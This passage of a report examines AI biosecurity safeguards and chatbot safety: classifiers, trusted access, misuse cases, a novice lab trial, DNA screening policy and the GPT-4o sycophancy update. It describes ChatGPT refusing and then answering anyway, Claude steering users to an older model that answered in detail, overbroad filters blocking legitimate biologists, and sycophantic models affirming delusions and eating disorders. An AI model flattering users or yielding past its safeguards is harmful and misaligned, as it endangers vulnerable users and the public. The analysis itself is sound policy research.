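A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss a project made up of ordinary-looking questions. Developers therefore also use software and staff to review an account's activity over weeks. If staff find something worrying, they can investigate, ban the account, and warn other developers or the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum says it is difficult to tell abuse from normal research without invading users' privacy.

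Monitoring of this kind needs records. Zvi reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required users to let it keep their data for 30 days. Many businesses dislike such terms. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud and by default leaves any human review to the customer. That could work for a hospital, which has good reason to catch a rogue employee, but a front company for a weapons programme would have no reason to report itself. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers may use the model with no data retention, so Anthropic has lost some of its ability to spot slow misuse by them.

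Trusted access programs look for good users instead of bad ones. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Before admitting an institution, OpenAI considers its governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims.

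Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The program lets vetted professionals use the Mythos 5.1 model with safeguards suited to research and development, while the model's other restrictions stay in place. When Anthropic released the model, it had enrolled only the first participants and limited access to organisations in the United States, so a scientist in Kenya or Brazil with a good reason to study a local disease would have had to wait.

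Vetting can fail too. The Frontier Model Forum warns of stolen identities, and of legitimate users who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Even honest scientists may not know what their work is for. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A check on such a researcher's qualifications and intentions would have found nothing wrong, so a developer has to look at the institution and its funding as well.

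Google DeepMind plans for much the same layers of safeguards as OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to find dangerous capabilities through testing, then keep them from attackers with security, access restrictions, monitoring and changes to the model. The details differ and are hard to compare, so nobody outside the companies could responsibly rank the three on biological safety. According to the Frontier Model Forum, all its members' safety frameworks include measures against misuse, but only some mention data filtering, custom-trained classifiers or staged release, and the frameworks do not specify which measures suit biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and that there is limited evidence of how well these work across real uses.

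### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, while Fable 5 went to everyone, with extra classifiers for biology, chemistry and hacking. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the service passed higher-risk requests to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

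Anthropic's own tests had worried the company. Its *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, describes an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours and the unrestricted model to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist produced better plans than all three pairs with one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

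Six pairs is a very small sample, and the graders could only guess how much time the model saved because no team did the task without AI. The task also had a protective aim, and its output was only on paper. Still, a lack of rare expertise is one of the main obstacles to developing a new weapon, and the exercise suggested that the model could partly make up for it.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for such risks. The lower one concerns significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons, and Anthropic treated the model as having crossed it. The higher one concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if it can stand in for the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of this threshold, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts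 and improve their chances of success.

Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. When the classifier flagged a query in Anthropic's own apps, an Opus model answered instead and the app notified the user. In software that programmers had connected to the model themselves, flagged requests failed unless the programmer had set up a fallback. Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from researchers, and Zvi called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad.

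Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the choice on the grounds that a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, and that a missed danger in biology could be catastrophic. This follows the formula, with a very large *H* and a *c* that rerouting keeps low. But delaying the launch would have avoided both the danger and the false positives. Anthropic chose to launch at once, which gave other users the model sooner but left biologists with the inconvenience of false positives.

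In August Anthropic revised the filter. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewrote the constitution to spell out which harmless uses were exempt, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

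#### What does the 85% measure?

The 85% reduction shows a real gain for ordinary users, but Anthropic has used the figure for two different quantities. In August, Anthropic said it was the fall in all biology-related fallbacks across its products. When it released Fable 5.1, the company said it was the fall in how often the safeguards fired on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. It gave no starting rate for either, so an 85% reduction could be a drop from 60% of requests to 9% or from 10% to 1.5%.

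Anthropic did not publish how many dangerous requests the old and new classifiers missed. It wrote that it had verified the new one would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which could mean 99% of the time or 80%.

The published fall in total blocks does not show how many dangerous requests the classifier misses. In the invented example, the strictest setting blocks 600,000 harmless requests and 99 dangerous ones. If a revised classifier blocks 90,000 harmless requests, total blocks fall by 85.0% whether it still catches 99 dangerous requests or only 50. Dangerous requests are so rare that even a disastrous rise in misses would barely change the total.

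Anthropic may have good reasons to keep examples of missed requests secret, since an attacker could copy them. Publishing a single miss rate on a test set would reveal much less. The rate would be an imperfect guide, because real attackers may think of approaches that the testers did not. But it would let readers see whether the August revision had improved the classifier or only moved the boundary between the requests it blocks and those it allows.

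The filter also doesn't cover every route to the model. Anthropic thought a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting at the unrestricted capabilities, for example by stealing the model, but it did not believe such states were prioritizing this. Overall, it rated the catastrophic risk from new chemical or biological weapons as low but very uncertain, and higher than for any of its previous models.

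### Five cases from Anthropic's users

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the closest thing there is to field evidence. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic says no private company had published such evidence about its own platform before. In all five cases, the scientists were from regions where Anthropic does not offer its service and got round its controls to use it. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and it did not claim that the scientists meant any harm.

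| Research | Claude models named | What the biology safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus | None | Blocked all exchanges about the application |
| Bird flu in mammals | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work to weak models, according to Anthropic |
| Grant application on viruses in the smallpox family | Opus 5 | Let the work through |
| Catalogue of animal venoms, with software to improve on them | None | Largely let the work through, by design |
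| Computer redesign of toxins | None | Largely let the work through, by design |

The grant application for the mosquito-borne virus is the clearest example of both a classifier succeeding and a ban failing. The proposed research, to be carried out by a military institute, could have served vaccine development or made the virus more dangerous. The classifier blocked the request in May 2026, which led staff to investigate. They found that dozens of life scientists were getting access through a reseller. Anthropic banned the accounts, told the authorities and other AI companies, and helped take down the networks involved.

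The operator returned within days and within weeks was again developing the service, which now sent sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of its written results. A ban limits an attacker's attempts only if the attacker cannot easily open another account, and this operator could. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, noted that Anthropic did not name the competing models or say whether they answered. If they did answer, the filter prevented little, because it moved the request to another company.

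In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models, to plan experiments and analyse data. Anthropic estimated that the models gave limited help, mostly clerical. It credits its classifiers, which block this kind of research on stronger models, with keeping the researcher on weaker ones. That is plausible, but Anthropic gives no count of blocked attempts on a stronger model, and the researcher might have chosen weak models because they are cheap. Even if Anthropic is right, pushing people towards weaker models will protect less as the weakest models on sale improve.

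The smallpox-family case suggests that this is already happening. A customer of another reseller had Opus 5 draft a grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, in about an hour. The classifier did not intervene because the work was dual use and explicitly aimed at weakening a virus. Opus 5 is also the model that takes over when Fable 5's filter blocks a biology request, so rerouting can withhold only what Fable 5 does better than Opus 5.

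In the venom and toxin cases, the classifier worked as Anthropic intended and still let the work proceed. It was meant to keep novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe, but these users were professionals studying new compounds, mostly for medical purposes such as painkillers. Some of the compounds could also serve as poisons. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep certain descriptions vague in progress reports for a national programme. Anthropic closed these accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, which would not have applied if the researchers had lived in a permitted country.

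None of the five cases involved Fable 5 or Mythos, so they are not direct evidence of how well Fable 5's stricter filter works. They also fall outside the main focus of GovAI's review, which is extreme misuse by people who do not work for a state. A classifier that a trained virologist can work around might still stop a lone beginner.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science and some had notable dual-use potential, though Gounder points out that the company did not say how many. The count is a minimum for that group in that month, because the search could find only users whom Anthropic had linked to those institutions. It covers only that group, so it cannot give a rate of misuse among Claude's users.

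### Can a classifier recognise intent?

Anthropic concluded from the venom and toxin cases that a classifier cannot be the only safeguard. It wrote that in highly technical dual-use work, nobody can reliably identify the user's intent from the request, so no boundary will both allow the benefits and prevent the harm. Further training does not solve this, because even a perfect classifier must treat identical requests alike, whether they come from a vaccine developer or a weapons developer. Telling the two apart requires knowing who they are, where they work and what they do next.

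Anthropic argues that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. It would keep classifiers for the most dangerous content, add checks on accounts and institutions, and retain enough data to detect misuse. The argument is convincing for capabilities that only the best models have. It is harder to apply to everyday work such as a grant application, which a widely available model can write in an hour, because Anthropic would have to vet a large part of the world's biologists and its competitors might not do the same.

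Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, objected to a more alarming reading of the cases, telling Gounder that it is impossible to determine whether or how the research was related to a state weapons programme. The germs already cause disease in various parts of the world, so scientists have good reason to study them. Military institutes, including American ones, study infectious diseases to protect their troops. To judge whether work belongs to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme.

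The attempts to get round Anthropic's controls are ambiguous too. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but says ambitious scientists might simply want the best tools. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers seeking the help that American and European colleagues already have.

Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, was much more alarmed. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Weber may have had reasons that are not in the published text, but what Anthropic has published better supports Koblentz's reading, which is also closer to the company's statement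 that it does not assert any intent to harm.

The disagreement affects how to judge the safeguards. If all five groups were doing legitimate science, then blocking the mosquito-borne virus application delayed legitimate research, and allowing the toxin research was right. If one of them worked for a weapons programme, Claude may have helped that group for weeks. Anthropic cannot tell from its logs whether any group was dangerous, so it cannot calculate how many dangerous users it missed. Governments may have some of the information it lacks, such as intelligence on an institute's real purpose.

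The safeguards can still be worthwhile despite Koblentz's objection, because a developer has to decide whether to answer before anyone can establish what a laboratory is for, and a small chance of catastrophe can justify refusing. But each developer currently makes that decision for itself. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases, and noted that its efforts were voluntary. No American law required the company to build the classifier that blocked the first grant application, or to tell anyone about it.

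## What do outside testing and biosecurity rules add?

People outside an AI company can compare several companies' models, publish results a company might prefer to keep quiet, and control the materials an attacker would still need after getting a chatbot's answer. They can also measure how much chatbots help attackers. Judging a filter requires that measurement, because refusing a request prevents little if the answer would not have helped.

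### Can a chatbot teach a beginner laboratory work?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot.) In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

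Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a well-equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no teacher and no written procedure. The five tasks, modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Before the trial began, the researchers chose success at the middle three tasks as the main outcome to measure. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

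| Result | Chatbots and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three main tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells to the required standard | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells to the required standard, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Chatbots made no statistically significant difference to the main result. The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with anything from chatbots cutting success by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

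The clearest sign that chatbots helped was in growing cells, where chatbot users succeeded about six days sooner on average. Their success rate was also higher, and the difference was statistically significant among regular attenders but not quite in the full group (P = 0.059). Chatbot users also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that chatbots multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is more likely than none, but the trial did not establish one.

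The trial had too few participants for work this difficult. Hong and colleagues designed it on the assumption that about 19% of people would succeed without chatbots and 40% with them. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Newer models may help beginners more, because some of the failures came from the models' errors rather than the beginners' technique. In the DNA task, chatbots often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology systems make fewer such errors. Physical technique may be harder to teach through text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. People may also learn to use chatbots better, since 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. However, the trial supplied the laboratory and simplified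 some tasks, so a real attacker would face obstacles that these beginners did not.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Expert opinion has also shifted within months before. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a research review in December 2024 found no immediate risk from the models available then, but by April 2025 OpenAI was warning that its models were approaching its "high risk" level.

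Chatbots look much more capable in written tests than in the laboratory trial. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory procedures. Anthropic has run controlled trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and Claude. A planning trial can detect help that a laboratory trial would miss, but it cannot show whether anyone could carry out the plan.

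Developers also had some involvement in the laboratory trial. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

### The scientists' transcripts

For an investigation published in April 2026, scientists gave The New York Times more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed how to obtain, produce or spread dangerous biological agents. Some of the scientists had tested models for AI companies. The newspaper left out the most sensitive details. It also reported that an AI company had hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a model before release. Relman said the company then added some safeguards, but he thought they were insufficient.

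In one conversation, ChatGPT refused to model the spread of biological material because the information would be too easy to misuse, then modelled it anyway. OpenAI said the example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. Google said its biology experts had judged some of the Gemini answers to be harmless and already public. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford said there is a difference between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act.

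The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the suggestions realistic and creative. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus by following instructions and compared the job to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together. He was more worried about experienced people, whom Hong and colleagues did not study.

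The transcripts prove that the safeguards let some alarming answers through. They cannot show how often this happens, because worried experts selected them. They also cannot show how much the answers add to what someone could find with a search engine. The experts knew what to ask and could recognise a useful answer, which a beginner might not be able to do.

A case in India came closer to real misuse. Police in Gujarat arrested a doctor and accused him of preparing a poison for an attack on behalf of Islamic State. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the information was already online. If so, ChatGPT may have saved him time without giving him anything he could not have found elsewhere.

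Google said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, including one for instructions on making a virus. The newspaper's questions may have prompted the change, or Google may have planned it as part of an ordinary update. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who supplied many of the transcripts, said Anthropic had adjusted Claude to refuse questions about a particular threat to crops. When reporters tried similar questions, Claude refused but suggested switching to an earlier version, which then answered in detail. Sanderford said the switch was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

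### What government testers can see

A scientist who uses the public version of a chatbot often cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate classifier. Government testers have had better access. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute on biological safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its classifiers and to Claude at several stages of development.

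Testers can use a model without guardrails to see how much dangerous knowledge the safeguards have to contain. With access to the classifiers and monitoring models, they can attack one layer at a time and tell the company which one failed. The testers were looking mainly for jailbreaks.

OpenAI says the collaborations included rapid feedback to resolve vulnerabilities and strengthened safeguards in widely used products. This is credible, since testers with this much access should find problems that outsiders miss, but the account comes from the company that made the repairs.

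The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By the time OpenAI described the work, CAISI had been testing its models for more than a year for risks that included chemical and biological ones. In May 2026 leading American companies agreed to submit models before release. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported that a group of agencies would test them for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The government did not disclose the terms of the agreements or say what would happen if a model did badly.

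The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it had not released the text. Stanciuc (2026) described the framework in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* as a way to test hacking ability, so it may add little on biology. In October, Scale AI published the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre, by then known as CAISSI. FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the benchmark would help agencies judge risks in chemistry.

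The think tank Third Way points out in *Check Before Launch* that companies can walk away from the voluntary arrangement at any time and that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for reliable, systematic testing. Private testers have even less leverage. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio says in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that testers' access varies between developers, and that companies often decide what to test and don't have to act on the findings.

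A test before release can also go out of date quickly. SecureBio runs a public tracker of how often models refuse risky biology questions. Its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that a model's score can change from one day to the next, and concluded that companies were modifying their safeguards after release. Some of the change could be chance, since a chatbot may answer the same question differently twice. But if companies change their safeguards that often, a government would have to keep testing after release.

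### A refused user can go elsewhere

Even a perfect filter protects only one company's service. Gounder reports that when Claude refused to help with the mosquito-borne virus application, one of Anthropic's five cases, the group behind it sent the request to a different AI model with weaker safeguards. The New York Times mentioned a report that found Google's latest model worse than its main rivals at refusing high-risk biology questions.

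Open-weight models are harder to control. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer then cannot ban those users, monitor their conversations or add a better filter to copies they already have. Regulators cannot recall those copies either, and their rules cannot bind a developer abroad.

One of the main arguments against restrictions, made in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, is that because of Chinese models, regulation would delay access to the most advanced capabilities by less than a year. If the delay were nine months, attackers would remain nine months behind for as long as the gap lasted, because the leading models keep improving along with the freely available ones. Governments could use that time to improve other defences. The delay is worth much less if nobody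 uses it, or if a nine-month-old model can already give an attacker all the help he needs.

Restrictions on American models can also make the gap matter more. CyberScoop reported in August 2026 that five Democratic senators had criticised the administration's unpredictable limits on these models, saying they increased the incentive to adopt Chinese open-weight models. A biologist who finds an American model unreliable for ordinary work has the same incentive. Checks on physical materials work whichever model the customer used.

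### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories often buy DNA by sending a sequence to a company that makes it chemically. A screening program compares the order with sequences from dangerous germs and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier can ask who the customer is and why they need the material before deciding whether to ship, refuse or report the order. Like an AI classifier, the software can't determine a customer's intentions, but the supplier can check their name, payment and delivery address.

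Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups developed screening software a few years later.

Tests have found serious gaps in suppliers' checks on customers and orders. In slides for the California State Assembly in May 2025, Esvelt described orders placed under a false name on behalf of an organisation that did no laboratory work. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped fragments that together would have been enough to produce a past pandemic virus. The test doesn't show that the buyer could have assembled the virus.

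AI has also made screening harder, because software that searches for known sequences may miss a new one that does the same job. The New York Times described a 2025 study in *Science* in which AI tools produced thousands of variants of dangerous agents that screening software failed to detect. The researchers proposed a fix for the software. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that screening based on lists will miss more AI-generated agents over time, and recommends screening that itself uses AI.

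#### Who has to screen?

Since 2024 the United States has tied screening to federal research money. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* made buying from suppliers that followed the framework a condition of life-sciences funding. In May 2025 an executive order told agencies to revise or replace it, and the White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes the main requirements:

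- Researchers with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, using software that NIST has verified.
- They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

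NIST will test suppliers and their software instead of relying on the suppliers' assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The government is phasing in the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027.

The main weakness is that the duty falls only on federally funded buyers. A company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and an attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. Suppliers that serve both markets may screen everyone, but NTI notes that nothing requires them to.

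*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Science, describes other weaknesses. Esvelt warned that someone might exploit the minimum length and the difficulty of connecting orders at different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy does not cover synthesizers already in use and that DNA can be altered without ordering it. Stanford's Drew Endy called compulsory verification real progress but questioned whether NIST would have the money to do so much so soon.

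Neither the United Kingdom nor the European Union had a general legal duty to screen when their main policies were published. British government guidance in 2024 asked suppliers to screen but did not require them to. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, which needed approval from the European Parliament and member governments. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could encourage screening abroad even without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

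#### Would broader screening work?

On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists leaders of American DNA manufacturers among the other signatories. A law would stop careless suppliers from undercutting the companies that already screen. It would also place the new duties on DNA sellers and not on the AI companies' own models, which may have made it easier for the AI companies to support.

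Fortune (2026) mentioned The New York Times' findings in its story about the letter. The investigation may have helped the campaign, but it cannot explain why the government began work on the November policy, because the executive order behind that policy came almost a year before the investigation. By April 2026, the administration had already missed its deadline.

Congress had not passed a general screening requirement by November. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would cover every supplier selling to American customers and provide for audits and adversarial tests. A House bill, H.R. 10197, went to committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the House and Senate proposals into one law and pass it early in the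 term that begins in January 2027.

The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even then, some suppliers would let dangerous orders through. If exactly 80% screened perfectly and a buyer sent the same dangerous order to five suppliers at random, he would have about a 67% chance of reaching at least one that did not screen. But he would almost certainly also reach at least one that did, so a duty to report suspicious orders could expose him even if another supplier shipped the material.

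Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. This limits what public debate can do, because a journalist who named the careless companies would give them a strong reason to improve but would also tell attackers which ones to order from until they did. A government inspector can press the same companies to improve without naming them publicly.

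### Should the United States require biological testing of models?

After Anthropic published its five cases, Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins complained that no US government policy requires developers to have their models assessed for biological risks that could threaten national security, Gounder reports. His criticism covered both general chatbots and biological AI models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences and can help scientists design proteins or viruses. Researchers at several universities have warned that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026).

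Inglesby said this in September 2026, and the newer federal measures do not fill the gap. The White House's July policy on high-risk research restricts two categories of research, according to Cobb (2026) in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. It also calls for monitoring the dangers of AI (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026), but it applies mainly to laboratories and their funders. The November policy regulates purchases of DNA. The White House accord that AI companies signed in autumn 2026 mentions biosecurity, but Panjabi (2026) explains in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that it is voluntary and leaves companies largely free to decide what safeguards they need and when a risk is serious enough to act.

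The government can intervene forcefully without a testing law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner reported in *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* that Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours and restored them gradually after negotiations. The senators who objected argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that testing needs a framework in law with clear rules that companies and customers can understand.

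Supporters of a law disagree about how far it should go. Third Way would ban the release of any of the most powerful models that failed a review. In testimony to Congress, Pannu (2025) recommended giving CAISI authority to identify the narrow group of biological models that pose risks to society, so that the rest could avoid special scrutiny. SecureBio would start with models that the government buys or uses, and would give developers some protection from liability if they submit to testing and address what it finds.

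Opponents reply that the danger is speculative while the harm to medicine is real. Cremieux wants rules to rest on data and careful study, not on imagined catastrophes. Other sceptics told The New York Times that chatbots mostly repeat public information, that making a virus takes years of practice, and that restrictions could hold back new drugs. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives them some support on beginners. But these objections apply more strongly to blocking biology questions than to testing models. A compulsory test would produce some of the data Cremieux asks for, and it need not stop any scientist from using a model.

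Testing takes time and staff, and a poor test can falsely reassure people. Test results also need to lead to action. Panjabi argues that governments should agree in advance which observations would trigger which actions, as his White House team did for bird flu. His warning signs include evidence that someone without advanced training has used AI to solve experimental problems that once needed expert judgement, and an order for a dangerous sequence designed by AI.

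Legislators would still have to choose the test. Written questions are quick, but a pass mark based on them could have kept mid-2025 models off the market, even though those models gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory. A laboratory trial measures that help more directly, but it is slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after developers had released newer models.

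## Have developers made chatbots safer for people in distress?

Tests generally show that the newest chatbots are much less likely to encourage suicide or feed a delusion than those of 2024 and early 2025. Developers and outsiders have run far more of these tests than laboratory trials of biological risk, because a researcher can test how a chatbot answers a distressed user in a few minutes, while a laboratory trial takes months. Researchers still disagree about whether the newest chatbots are safe enough, and testing a chatbot's answers cannot show how they affect the people who read them.

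### How a chatbot can make a crisis worse

Sycophancy comes partly from the training stage described earlier, which makes highly rated answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. People often like agreement, so a man who thinks his colleagues are plotting against him may give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees with him and a thumbs-down to one that suggests seeing a doctor. Over many such ratings the model learns to agree, although nobody at the company intended this.

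Long conversations add to the danger. A chatbot bases each reply on what came before, so after hundreds of messages that treat a delusion as fact, the next reply is more likely to do the same. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards become less reliable as a conversation goes on, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, found the same pattern when they replayed real conversations from 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more of the earlier conversation, it produced more delusional content and discouraged violence less often. The chatbot's earlier replies did not fully account for the change.

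Fiction and role-play can also get past the safeguards, sometimes without the user intending it. Someone may ask for a story about a character's suicide when the character is really them, and the model may treat it as an ordinary writing task. Sarah Schwettmann, chief scientist of Transluce, told Axios that models are poor at detecting this. While she was studying the problem, a friend showed her fiction about suicide that Claude had been writing, which included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Refusing all such requests would also turn away novelists and people who write about dark feelings to cope with them.

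### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on Thursday 24 April, and every user had it by Friday. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

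OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, recent data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with other users'. The group liked the update, but this was weak evidence of safety because much the same kind of approval had helped to skew the training. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to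 the test results and launched the update.

According to OpenAI's account, the safety tests that could stop a launch focused mostly on malicious users and, for the most advanced models, covered biological weapons. Staff did test answers to questions about suicide. But nobody was responsible for stopping a launch because the model was too agreeable, even though far more users would encounter an agreeable chatbot than would ask about weapons.

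By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The change reduced the worst effects. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy, to give more weight to its testers' impressions, and to block future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

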